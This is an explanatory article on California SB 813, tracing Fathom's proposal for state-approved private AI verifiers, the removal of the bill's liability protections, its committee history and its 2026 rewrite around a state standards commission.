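# California SB 813 and Fathom's proposal for independent AI verification organizations

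## Fathom, Senator McNerney and the idea behind the bill (to March 2025)

Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) is a California law that sets up state approval for private organizations that assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Its author was Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, and its sponsor was Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI policy. In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside group that proposes it and campaigns for it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency (GovOps) to work out by 1 January 2028 how to designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which AI companies do not have to hire.

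When McNerney announced the bill in March 2025, it would have given developers protection against injury lawsuits if a private organization had certified their AI product. Amendments first weakened that protection and then removed it. The bill kept the idea of state-approved private verifiers, which people had been advocating before the bill existed.

### Why private verifiers

AI developers mostly test their own models and report on their own safeguards. The backers of SB 813 wanted qualified outsiders to do some of that work, as ISE Magazine reported in *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Tests written into statute would be hard to keep current, because models change faster than statutes and every correction needs another bill. Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of Fathom and now its chief executive, described the danger as "freezing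 a single test into law". A regulatory agency could move faster than a legislature, but supporters of the bill doubted that it could move fast enough or hire people who understand the newest systems.

If neither the legislature nor an agency sets rules, the courts do it by default, through the law of negligence. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care. The injured person generally has to show that the defendant owed them care, fell short of what a reasonable person would have done, and so caused the harm. The court decides after the event what ordinary care required. Courts have a long record of practice to draw on when judging a driver or a surgeon, but very little when judging the developer of a large AI model. In comments to an expert panel that Newsom had appointed, Fathom objected that lawsuits would leave non-experts to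 set the standard one case at a time. It wanted specialists to define the standard in advance.

*Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, presented the opposing case. It argued that liability compensates the injured, and that the prospect of it makes companies careful before anyone gets hurt. The staff saw no reason to exempt AI from the standard that applies to everyone else. Both points are sound. Much of the fight over SB 813 was about how much deterrence to give up in return for clearer standards.

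Freedman and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, described the proposal on *Private Governance*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The government would state the safety outcomes it wants. Competing private certifiers would write detailed technical standards meant to achieve those outcomes, and check companies against them. The first version of SB 813 called these certifiers "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs) and had the Attorney General decide which ones qualified. Fathom wanted their members to include independent experts and people from industry and civil society. Participation would be voluntary, and developers who joined could choose their MRO. The state could revoke an MRO's licence, for instance if its methods became obsolete.

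Joining was voluntary, and the legal protection was the incentive to join. Fathom also expected the scheme to spread. Every American state has its own negligence law, so another state could recognize the same MROs. Freedman told a reporter that the result could be a policy "that can be national, even if it's not federal". The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney excerpted the reporter's article under the title *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules*.

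A developer that found one MRO's demands too heavy could switch to a competitor. Fathom counted this as a strength because MROs, fearing that a competitor would undercut them, would look for standards that let companies keep innovating. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee saw a possible race to the bottom, with certifiers lowering their standards to win clients. Which of the two happens depends mostly on whether the state can recognize a lax certifier. That takes technical knowledge, and the state's lack of it was a large part of the case for using private bodies. Several groups made this point to the committee in 2025, doubting that the Attorney General's office had either the staff or the expertise.

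### Where the idea came from

Fathom named one written source for its model, *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance*, a paper by Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Hadfield praised the bill in McNerney's announcement and presented the proposal on the podcast with Freedman, and Fathom (2025) listed her as a senior advisor among its new staff that October. The paper is the only connection found between Clark and the bill, and it does not by itself make Clark or Anthropic a party to the bill.

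Dean Ball, then a policy researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, had been writing about "private governance", meaning standards that private bodies devise and the government oversees. In January 2025 Fathom (2025) made Ball one of its first fellows, to develop such frameworks. Two months later McNerney's office quoted Ball praising SB 813 and gave only the university post. Readers would have taken Ball for an academic with no stake in the bill, rather than a fellow appointed by its sponsor to work on its central idea. Ball soon left for the White House, helped with its AI Action Plan, and then rejoined Fathom's fellows. Ball's praise should not count as an outside endorsement, although these ties do not make the argument wrong.

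Fathom also traces the proposal to its own research. In *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*, Freedman described a review of how the United States had come to govern earlier technologies that were once new and poorly understood. The two accounts are broadly compatible, with Hadfield and Clark supplying the theory and Fathom looking for precedents and for a state willing to try it.

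### Fathom

Fathom launched in July 2024 with $25 million. In its announcement, Fathom (2024) named three founders: Blake Pierson, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, as chief executive; Freedman as chief strategic officer; and Julie Crabill as head of communications. Pierson was still chief executive in October 2025. Fathom's current team page lists Freedman as chief executive and Bri Treece, whom the launch announcement did not mention, as co-founder and president.

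Before Fathom, Freedman implemented Colorado's system for regulating legal cannabis, which meant creating rules for an industry that had never had any. Freedman then became a partner at Forbes Tate Partners, a Washington government affairs firm, where, according to CSIS's *A New Vision for Advancing AI Governance with Andrew Freedman* (2025), Freedman ran coalition work on technology and newly regulated sectors.

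At the launch Fathom also released a poll. Two thirds of voters thought the federal government had a role in setting guardrails for AI, but 57% did not trust it to govern AI properly. They split 50 to 47 on whether the companies could do so, and 65% said they would trust a "public-private coalition". The later bill takes a similar approach, but the poll supports it only loosely. Voters could trust a coalition in general without agreeing that a private certificate should protect a company in court, and the poll as Fathom reported it did not cover that question.

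Fathom says on its home page, *Building solutions to navigate the transition to a world with AI*, that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no donations from corporations, including the leading AI labs and big technology companies. It did not name the philanthropists there or at its launch, so outsiders cannot check where the money comes from. Its tax filing for 2024, summarized in Cause IQ's *Fathom Ai*, shows $12.1 million in contributions and $5.8 million in spending, including a $1 million grant to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

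Fathom is a charity, and American tax law limits how much lobbying a charity may do, so it lobbies through a separate body, Meridian Governance, Inc. Meridian is in the tax category for business leagues and reported no lobbying in 2024. Fathom's stated rule against corporate donations covers Fathom itself and does not mention Meridian.

Much of Fathom's early work was bringing people together. In January 2025 it held the first Ashby Workshops, an invitation-only event with panels and scenario exercises, in Middleburg, Virginia. By Fathom's count, 180 leaders from government, business, universities and civil society attended. The fellowship for Ball followed within weeks, and the bill within three months.

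### What Fathom did for SB 813

Fathom did more than endorse SB 813. Before any state had taken up the idea, Freedman wrote that Fathom hoped one would create MROs "as we envision them". Freedman's *Fathom on Private AI Governance* argued that a federal law was unrealistic and that the states had to go first. On 1 April 2025, the date given on its website (Fathom, 2025), Fathom told the governor's panel that it was developing potential California legislation for voluntary certification bodies and had already sponsored a bill of that kind. Work on the text therefore seems to have continued after the bill was public. McNerney's office confirmed that Fathom was sponsoring SB 813 through Meridian, and in January 2026 the California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) still listed Fathom as the bill's only source.

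Fathom also promoted the bill. In April 2025 it published an open letter from 21 scholars, four of whom had been listed as its advisers and researchers since the launch. CalMatters' *Fathom*, an entry in a database of positions on California bills, records the organization's support for SB 813 and AB 1405, a separate bill to register AI auditors with GovOps.

These documents show only that Fathom proposed the model and helped develop the legislation. They don't identify who wrote the bill's clauses, which wording came from Fathom and which from McNerney's staff, or how Fathom and McNerney came to work together.

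Fathom stood to gain a role under the bill. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee described it to senators as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO". They added that Fathom thought only a handful of organizations, including itself, had the necessary expertise. Three advocacy groups that opposed the bill wondered whether anyone in the country except Fathom, its sponsor, could meet the requirements.

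Fathom's nonprofit status only partly answers this. Its rule about corporate money covers donations, but an MRO would presumably be funded by fees from the AI companies whose products it certified. On the other hand, an organization that believes in a new kind of institution and has spent a year studying it is a natural candidate to run one, and Fathom's ambition need not have been about money. Fathom was also open enough about it with the committee's staff that they printed it.

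Fathom does not appear to have publicly answered the criticism or announced that it has dropped the plan. Its team page now lists a vice president for "AI Assurance Provider Services" and a director of member services. Those titles suggest that it intends to serve verifiers rather than be one, but they aren't conclusive, and the final law allows a nonprofit to apply.

### McNerney and the veto of SB 1047

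McNerney holds a doctorate in mathematics and served in the US House of Representatives from 2007 to 2023. In the state Senate, he represents San Joaquin County and the Tri-Valley part of Alameda County. He also supported some AI mandates. In the same month as SB 813, he introduced SB 7, which would have required human oversight of AI in the workplace, and SB 833, which would have required state agencies to put a human in charge of AI that runs critical infrastructure such as energy and transport.

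In 2024, however, Newsom vetoed a mandate for the most advanced models, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the Legislature had passed. The bill would have required developers of powerful AI models, and companies that rent out the computing power to train them, to put safeguards against critical harms in place. It would also have created a state body to oversee the field. In his veto message, Newsom questioned whether the law should select models by the cost and amount of computation used to develop them or by the actual risk they pose. He also noted that methods for handling catastrophic risk were still changing quickly.

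Newsom remained open to regulating AI after vetoing SB 1047. In September 2024, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) announced that he had asked leading experts to help develop workable guardrails and would return to the matter with the Legislature in its next session. He wanted a solution "adaptable to this fast-moving technology". Another bill like SB 1047 would have invited a second veto, but a voluntary scheme that kept technical standards out of the statute avoided both objections in his veto message. The expert panel's draft report, released in March 2025, strengthened the case for such a scheme by recommending more transparency and third-party assessment of AI. McNerney announced SB 813 the following week as a "third way".

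The label made the bill sound somewhat better than it was. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee saw SB 813 as nearly the reverse of SB 1047, because SB 1047 would have set a minimum for safety practice and they read SB 813 as setting a maximum. On their reading, a developer would do just enough to keep its certificate, and the law would excuse it for any harm that followed.

### From occupational therapy to AI

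Official records date the introduction of SB 813 to Friday, 21 February 2025. But Senator Jerry McNerney's office, in *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, said he introduced it on a Wednesday, a week after the panel's report. The February text was almost certainly about occupational therapy, and the AI proposal replaced it under the same number. The legislative tracker PRIA still lists SB 813 under the title *Occupational therapy*, and the Senate first sent it to the committee on business and professions, which deals with occupational licensing. McNerney amended the bill on Wednesday, 26 March. Californian legislators often replace a bill's text in this way, a practice called "gut and amend", which lets an author bring in a new subject after the deadline for new bills has passed.

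A policy committee in the house where the bill was introduced first examines its substance, and the committee's staff publish an analysis. If the bill would cost the state money, it then goes to the Appropriations Committee, which puts the more expensive bills on its "suspense file" and later decides on all of them at a single hearing. Many bills go no further, often with little public explanation. The bill must then pass a vote of the full house, and the process repeats in the other house. If the second house changes the text, the first must agree to the changes (known as concurrence) before the governor can sign or veto the bill. Sessions last two years, so a bill that stalls in the first year can come back in the second, as SB 813 did.

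Because its subject had changed, the bill needed a new policy committee. On 2 April 2025 it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, which handles civil liability.

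## The first version: certification as protection from lawsuits (March to May 2025)

The bill text sent to the Judiciary Committee, dated 26 March 2025, mostly described how a private body could become an MRO and what it then had to do. The last section, two sentences long, gave certified AI protection in court. Most of the argument that spring was about those two sentences, but how much they mattered depended on who could issue certificates and on what terms.

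### How an organization would become an MRO

Any entity could apply. Sen. McNerney's office had described the MROs as nonprofit panels, but the text, which CalMatters reproduces in its Digital Democracy database, did not require them to be nonprofits. An applicant had to send the Attorney General a plan. It had to explain how the applicant would audit AI models and applications, to check that their developers had exercised "heightened care" and followed best practices, before and after release, to prevent injury and property damage. The plan also had to address specific high-impact risks:

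- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats
- "malign persuasion", which the bill did not define
- model autonomy and exfiltration, meaning models that act on their own or get out of their developer's control

The rest of the plan covered how the applicant would run its certification scheme. The applicant had to say how developers would disclose risks and incidents to it, how long a certificate would last, and how large an update would require a new one. It had to protect whistleblowers at certified companies and explain what it would do when a certified company stopped complying. It could hire "security vendors", outside firms that test AI systems (for instance by attacking them to find weaknesses), if the plan set out how it would train and certify those firms. An applicant could tailor its plan to one segment of the market. Staff of the California Senate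 Judiciary Committee noticed that nothing would limit it to that segment, so an MRO with a plan for medical AI could have certified self-driving software.

The bill contained no technical standards. The Attorney General had to decide whether a plan "ensures acceptable mitigation of risk", considering the applicant's personnel, the rigor of its methods, its ability to develop measurable standards and its independence from the AI industry. The Attorney General could not modify a plan. A designation lasted three years, and the MRO could then apply for another.

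### Certification and oversight

Once designated, an MRO had to carry out its plan, certify those who met its requirements, and decertify products that no longer met them. Every year it had to report to the Legislature and the Attorney General on what AI models could do, the risks and benefits it had observed, the combined results of its assessments, and whether companies had made the fixes it prescribed. It had to keep its documents for ten years.

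The bill also required each MRO to audit its own independence every year, covering its board, funding, resources and the role of civil society in its work, and to send the findings to the Attorney General. The committee's staff pointed out that the bill set no threshold for independence. Apart from this self-audit and the annual report, the bill gave the Attorney General no specific way to monitor an MRO.

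The Attorney General could revoke a designation on five grounds:

- The plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The MRO systematically failed to follow its plan.
- A material change compromised its independence from the industry.
- New technology had made its methods obsolete.
- An AI product it had certified caused significant harm.

The last ground gave an MRO some reason to worry about how its certified products performed. But revocation was optional, and it was the bill's only penalty for an MRO.

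### The affirmative defense

A defendant sued over personal injury or property damage caused by AI could have raised an affirmative defense that the model or application was certified by an MRO at the time of the injury. An affirmative defense defeats a claim even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true. The defendant would have had to prove only that the certificate existed, regardless of whether anyone had been careful. The defense would not have applied to claims of intentional misconduct.

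This protection was broader than some accounts of the bill suggested. The defense did not require a court to consider a developer's effort to comply, and companies that deployed a certified product could use it too. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* instead described limited protection for developers who could show a genuine, documented effort to comply. The committee's staff called the result "near total immunity" and gave the example of a certified companion chatbot that encouraged a user to commit suicide. Another pending bill, SB 243, would have let the family sue, but SB 813 would have blocked the claim.

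The timing rule also favored defendants. Three advocacy groups imagined an armed AI drone that accidentally shot down a passenger plane. Its developer would keep the defense even if the MRO had begun to decertify it, and even if the Attorney General was taking action against the MRO, because the certificate was still valid on the day of the crash.

### The self-driving fleet

In the staff's main example, a company buys certified self-driving software for its fleet and notices serious safety problems with it. The company sends the vehicles onto public streets anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian.

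Under ordinary negligence law, the pedestrian's family can sue both the fleet company and the developer. The case against the fleet company is strong because it knew about the problems. To win against the developer, the family has to show that it designed or tested the software less carefully than a reasonable developer would have. The developer could present its certificate as evidence of care, and the court would weigh it along with the other evidence.

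With the affirmative defense, the family could hold neither of them liable. The company was careless and perhaps reckless, but it did not intend to kill anyone. The staff thought the Attorney General might be the only party left to hold liable, for having designated the MRO. They also saw that the exception for intentional misconduct would discourage companies from investigating suspected faults, since what they learned could later be used to show intent.

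Before the hearing, McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption. If an MRO had certified the product at the time of the injury, the court would presume that the developer had exercised reasonable care. The plaintiff could rebut this by "the introduction of admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption". The presumption applied only in suits against developers, so the fleet company would again be subject to ordinary negligence law. To rebut it, the family would need evidence about the developer itself, such as an expert's testimony that its testing fell short. Evidence that the fleet company knew about the faults would not be enough unless the developer had known too.

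As written, the presumption changed little. California's Evidence Code already puts the burden of proving a lack of care on the person who alleges it, so the family would have needed such evidence anyway. Some presumptions in the Code drop out of a case once the other side offers evidence that could support the opposite finding, while others require the other side to prove the opposite. The bill did not specify which kind it meant, but its wording fits the first. Senator Thomas Umberg, the committee's chair, read it that way. According to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, he said that admissible evidence of substandard care would be enough to defeat the presumption.

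Leora Gershenzon, who testified against the bill, thought the presumption would still make it harder for plaintiffs to prove their case, and so give companies a reason to do less about safety. That could be true when the plaintiff can't easily get evidence from inside the developer and has little evidence beyond the accident itself. In most other cases Umberg's reading seems right. But if so, the amendment also removed most of what the bill offered developers, because a company has little reason to pay for a certificate that protects it only until the plaintiff produces evidence the plaintiff needed anyway.

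### Two kinds of opponents

Consumer and civil society groups objected most to the protection from lawsuits. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already consider a good MRO standard when deciding whether a company had acted reasonably. On that view, the affirmative defense would matter mainly when the standard was inadequate, which is when injured people most need to be able to sue. This was the best argument against the first version. Supporters could answer that a company would have earned its protection in advance, because certification demanded "heightened care". They could also cite the bill's findings, which said that legal safeguards encourage responsible development. But the bill did not define heightened care, and a court could not have checked whether the company had exercised it.

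The drone example came from three groups, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity Action. They also objected to giving public power to private bodies with so little direction. As they read the bill, the Attorney General had to designate at least one MRO even if no applicant was good enough. The Attorney General also could not act on a plan that was misleading but not "materially" so, or on repeated harm that never became "significant". The groups wanted lawmakers to regulate AI like other products that can do substantial harm.

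McNerney replied at the hearing that the Attorney General would oversee the MROs' governance and accountability and leave technical decisions to the experts. His reply left the worry about a race to the bottom mostly unanswered. The bill's findings predicted a "race to the top", in which certification would give companies a market advantage. For that to happen, customers would need to tell a demanding certificate from an easy one, and the bill did little to help them.

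In the letters that the committee's staff quoted, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, objected to how the scheme would work but not to protecting developers from lawsuits. The Chamber thought the Attorney General's office was the wrong agency because it lacked technical expertise. It also wanted objective criteria in place of terms such as "significant harm", "heightened care" and "acceptable mitigation of risk". TechNet wanted California to build on established standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, rather than create new ones. Both thought the MROs would leave out industry's knowledge of how to apply safety rules at scale. Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, also opposed the bill.

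McNerney more or less conceded the point about the choice of agency. He said his office had looked at other bodies and that the Attorney General was "the least bad place to put it", with fees from the MROs likely to pay for the work. He also said he had meant industry experts to help write the standards, alongside academics and nonprofits. The bill's text neither guaranteed industry experts a place nor barred them, and only required the Attorney General to consider an applicant's independence. Any amendment on industry's role would have pleased one set of opponents at the expense of the other, because the advocacy groups wanted the MROs further from the industry and the trade associations wanted them closer.

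### The open letter and Reason's qualified welcome

The committee listed only Fathom and 21 individuals as supporters. The 21 had signed the open letter to lawmakers that Fathom (2025) published on 17 April. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, as well as the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig.

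The signers agreed that AI outpaces traditional agencies, but saw this as a reason to try a new kind of governance rather than to do without guardrails. Under SB 813, independent experts could keep improving the standards while remaining accountable to the government, and developers who joined would receive benefits, "including certain legal protections under state law". The signers acknowledged that they might disagree about other AI policies.

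Decoded's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* presented the letter as a sign that a narrower bill could win over people who had opposed the previous year's SB 1047. The letter showed that respected researchers liked the general model. It is weaker evidence that they supported the affirmative defense, which was still in the bill when they signed. The letter mentioned the legal protections in half a sentence and did not discuss who would bear the cost when a certified product hurt someone. People who worried about AI's risks could evidently disagree about whether to relax liability. To show how serious those risks were, the committee's staff had quoted a 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and had named Russell among its signers.

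The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, liked the bill for a different reason, seeing it as a voluntary, predictable alternative to both heavy regulation and rules set through lawsuits. But it warned lawmakers against deciding too early what AI rules should exist and who should certify compliance, and it worried that voluntary bodies could acquire coercive power. It cited the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against FINRA over its attempt to expel a brokerage without adequate government review.

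That ruling was preliminary, and the comparison is imperfect. FINRA can put a brokerage out of business, while an MRO could only refuse or withdraw a certificate, leaving the developer free to keep selling its product. The warning would have applied more strongly if the state had later made certification compulsory, a possibility McNerney raised at the hearing.

### The Judiciary vote and the May text

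At the hearing on 29 April 2025, Senator Akilah Weber Pierson asked how long a certificate would last, because developers sometimes discover a fault only after their product has been in use for a while. She described health care tools that had seemed unbiased until people went back to the patient data. A patient harmed by such a tool might then face a presumption based on an outdated certificate. McNerney answered that certificates would carry dates and that their validity would depend on how the technology developed. A witness for the bill added that the standards were meant to include continued monitoring and incident reporting. The bill required each MRO's plan to specify how long certificates lasted but set no maximum. Weber Pierson did not vote.

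The committee passed the bill 10 to 0, with three members not voting. Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, voted for it. The vote was on the amended bill, so it does not show that ten senators would have accepted the affirmative defense.

The new text came out on 1 May. Besides the presumption, it required the Attorney General to adopt regulations setting minimum requirements for plans and conflict-of-interest rules for MROs. The conflict-of-interest rules had to cover reporting on an MRO's board and donors, and make its income from certification transparent. The Attorney General could also charge applicants and MROs fees to cover its costs. The disclosure rules addressed part of the criticism about independence, but they would not have stopped developers from seeking out the most lenient MRO. The vague terms remained, and any clarification was left to the regulations.

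One of the agreed amendments was supposed to make clear that MROs certified products, not companies. Under the new text, MROs were to certify models and applications. But the definition of an MRO still referred to certifying developers' heightened care, and another clause now required MROs to "ensure" that care, which would be hard for them to do because their clients could leave.

### Held in committee

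The bill then went to the California Senate Appropriations Committee. The committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the Department of Justice's costs for designating MROs as unknown but potentially significant. Committee staff also expected costs for the courts. A day in court costs about $10,500 in staff time, so if the bill led to more than ten extra days, the total could reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. The staff reasoned that the presumption might encourage people to bring claims they would not otherwise have brought, which is puzzling because the presumption helped developers, not the people suing them.

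Even so, the bill's expected cost was well above the $50,000 threshold for the Senate's suspense file, according to *Held in suspense*. The California Senate Appropriations Committee put it there on 12 May by 7 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. On 23 May the committee held the bill. Its *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results May 23, 2025* (2025) lists SB 813 as "Held in Committee and under submission" and gives no reason. *AI Legislative Update* (2025) reported that the committee had made it a two-year bill, due to return early in 2026.

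The bill survived because the legislative session lasts two years, but the official record does not settle why the committee stopped it. Its costs were uncertain, although fees might have covered some of them, and it had opponents on both sides and little organized support beyond its sponsor. Any of these may have influenced the decision. The committee does not seem to have opposed McNerney's AI bills in general, because on the same day it voted 6 to 0 to pass his SB 833, on human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure. Its chair, Anna Caballero, had voted for SB 813 in the Judiciary Committee less than four weeks earlier. The bill's history shows no further action until 5 January 2026, when McNerney amended it again.

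## The rewrite around a state commission (January to July 2026)

When Sen. Jerry McNerney returned to SB 813, independent evaluation of AI had official backing in California, but no law required it. The governor's expert panel had published its final report in June 2025. The panel's leaders included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, according to Sen. Wiener's office. McNerney's office counts independent, third-party evaluation among the report's primary recommendations.

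SB 53, Wiener's successor to the vetoed SB 1047, became law that September. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework explaining whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework must also cover their use of outside assessors. An earlier draft would have required these companies to hire an independent auditor starting in 2030. Amendments removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The law does not define who would be qualified to act as an auditor.

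### The January text

The text of 5 January 2026 renamed the MROs "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) and moved the job of designating them from the Attorney General to a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission, which GovOps was to set up. This partly addressed the Chamber of Commerce's complaint that the Attorney General's office lacked technical expertise.

The commission would have had eight members: the Attorney General, the state's Director of Emergency Services and six people chosen by the governor, including representatives of workers, civil society and research institutions. The bill's text, which CalMatters reproduces, barred members from working for a company that developed or deployed AI, and from owning shares in an AI developer except through a fund. After leaving the commission, they would have had to wait a year before taking a job with an IVO. Besides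 designating IVOs, the commission would have compared their standards and advised state agencies on buying and using AI.

Like the MROs, IVOs would have certified AI products, but their plans had to be more specific. An applicant had to propose a definition of acceptable risk, choose measurable indicators, set targets for them, and explain how it would monitor a product that its developer modified after certification. These requirements addressed part of the earlier criticism about vagueness, although the applicant still wrote the definition of acceptable risk and the commission still could not modify the plan. The bill became weaker on conflicts of interest. The 2025 text had required the Attorney General to adopt rules for MROs, while the new text only allowed the commission to adopt them for IVOs.

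The rewrite's biggest change was to remove the presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care, so a certificate no longer had any stated effect in court. It also removed the findings in favor of lowering litigation risk to encourage investment.

Neither McNerney nor Fathom appears to have publicly explained the deletion. It removed what consumer groups had objected to most, and if Umberg had read the presumption correctly, developers lost little. In its letter to senators, excerpted by the California Senate Rules Committee, Fathom still described the bill as combining "legal risk mitigation" with business incentives. TechNet still opposed the bill and now complained that it lacked "clear incentives".

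TechNet had a point, because certification would cost money and expose a company's faults to outsiders, and the bill no longer offered anything definite in return. Fathom compared IVOs to the body that writes American accounting standards and to LEED, the certification scheme for green buildings. The accounting comparison is weak, because public companies have to follow those standards. LEED is a closer comparison, because developers pay for its label when tenants and buyers value it, and SB 813 would have depended on AI's customers valuing certification in the same way.

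McNerney gave another reason for voluntary standards in his office's *CA Senate Approves McNerney’s Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that if Congress overrode state laws regulating AI, standards would be the only tool left. A broad enough federal law could also have stopped a state commission, but voluntary standards would have been a less obvious target than a mandate.

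### The Senate votes

The Senate Appropriations Committee, which had held the bill in May 2025, passed it 5 to 2 on 22 January. Senators Kelly Seyarto and Megan Dahle cast the first votes against it in any committee. Five days later the full Senate passed it 31 to 7. McNerney's office called the vote bipartisan, and Suzette Valladares was the only Republican to vote for the bill. Weber Pierson, who had not voted in the Judiciary Committee after asking about outdated certificates, voted yes.

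Senators had little information about what the commission would cost. The staff analysis for the floor vote gave no figure for it and repeated the estimates from 2025, which included court costs from a presumption that was no longer in the bill.

The same analysis listed nine opponents. Seven had opposed the bill in 2025. The two new ones were the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. Staff did not print either group's reasons. The Consumer Attorneys of California and three other advocacy groups were still on the list, even though their main objection no longer applied. They may have had other objections, such as to the delegation of public power to private bodies, or staff may have carried over their old positions. None of the four was registered as an opponent when the Assembly took up the bill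 in July.

### A different commission in June

The Assembly did not send the bill to a committee until May, and on 16 June McNerney rewrote it again. The next day, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026), he announced a partnership with Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Her bill, AB 1405, would register AI auditors, and his would supply the standards they would apply. Neither bill could take effect unless both became law, they said in *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, published by McNerney's office. Bauer-Kahan also chaired the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which was about to hear SB 813.

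The commission moved to the Business and Consumer Services Agency, which was due to open on 1 July 2026. It shrank to seven members and no longer excluded the industry, and the bill dropped the January text's ban on owning shares in AI developers. The governor would appoint five members: one from an AI business with more than 100 workers, one from a smaller AI business, an academic who studied AI safety, and representatives of civil society and workers. The Attorney General and the president of the state's accountancy board would fill the other seats. In 2025 the trade associations had complained that the bill left out their members, who would now hold two of the seven seats.

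Less visibly, the rewrite dropped much of the model Fathom had brought to California. In that model, private bodies would write competing standards and the state would check whether they were good enough. Under the June text, the commission would write the standards and private auditors would apply them. Outside experts could submit proposals for the more demanding standards, but the commission would evaluate those proposals. The rewrite also removed certification and the plans that applicants had to submit.

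This made a race to the bottom less likely, because an auditor could no longer attract clients by writing easier rules. An auditor could still apply the commission's rules leniently, and the bill did not stop companies from choosing the one they expected to be most lenient. The change also gave up the main advantage Fathom had claimed for private bodies, that they could revise standards faster than the state, because a public commission would now have to keep the standards current.

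### Two tiers of standards

The commission would have written "minimum compliance standards" for judging whether an AI system met the safety, efficacy, reliability and security requirements necessary to comply with California law. It would also have written "advanced safety standards" for judging whether a system substantially exceeded those requirements, followed emerging best practices and achieved demonstrable results. Any registered auditor could have checked minimum compliance. IVOs would have been the auditors with proven expertise in the advanced assessments, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff called them "super-auditors".

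An auditor applying the minimum standard to a companion chatbot, a product that simulates a friend or partner, would check the duties in SB 243. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff had used SB 243 as an example against the 2025 bill, and it was now law. It requires the operator to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise believe it was human, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis line. The auditor would check whether the disclosure appears when it should and whether the crisis referral works when a tester writes openly about suicide.

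An IVO using the advanced standard would assess how safe the chatbot is in practice. SB 813 left the actual tests to the commission, but an IVO might, for example, check whether the chatbot still recognizes distress after weeks of conversation, or when a teenager only hints at it. The IVO would also consider whether the operator follows its own safety rules and whether the chatbot needs another assessment later. A chatbot could plausibly pass the minimum audit and fail the advanced one. Its operator would have broken no law, and SB 813 did not require it to publish the result.

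Amendments in July made the two tiers harder to tell apart. The June text required the commission to consider foreseeable misuse, affected groups and the appropriate level of risk only when it wrote advanced standards. The July text extended these criteria to both tiers. In a minimum audit of the chatbot, the auditor might then have had to judge whether its overall risk was acceptable, which SB 243 does not require.

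### The Assembly Privacy Committee

The committee's staff were far more favorable than the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff had been a year earlier, though the bill was now very different. They pointed out that several California bills, including SB 53 and SB 243, had started with a requirement for independent audits, and that none had become law with it intact. To explain this, they quoted a letter against AB 1405 in which the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations called the field of AI auditing "virtually non-existent", without standards for audits or for auditors' conduct. The staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who could audit and by what rules, which SB 813 and AB 1405 would provide.

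That explanation assumes the trade associations gave their real reasons. Companies may also oppose mandatory audits because audits are expensive and can embarrass them, and better standards would not change that. The Chamber and TechNet did not support SB 813 either, although they could say without contradiction that they wanted the standards to come from established bodies rather than California.

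The staff also quoted a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that called for mandatory third-party testing of models above a certain computing threshold. SB 813 was much less demanding, but mandatory testing would need qualified testers, and supporters presented the two bills as a way to get them. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the committee that there were no reliable standards for who was qualified to test advanced AI. It supported a standing commission that could update standards without new legislation, and thought the advanced tier would give developers a credible way to show that they had exceeded the minimum.

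Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, emphasized that the state would choose the outcomes it wanted, such as safety and privacy, while independent experts would verify whether AI systems achieved them. The Little Hoover Commission, which investigates how California's government works, cited its 2024 recommendation for a council to oversee AI in state operations. That recommendation fitted the bill's January text better, because the June rewrite had removed the proposed state commission's duty to advise agencies on the AI they bought and used.

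The bill had more listed supporters than in the Senate, including children's groups, privacy groups and Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms and might gain business from the bill. TechNet and the Valley Industry and Commerce Association, a Los Angeles-area business association, opposed it. The Chamber said it would oppose the bill unless McNerney amended it.

### What the critics asked for and what they got

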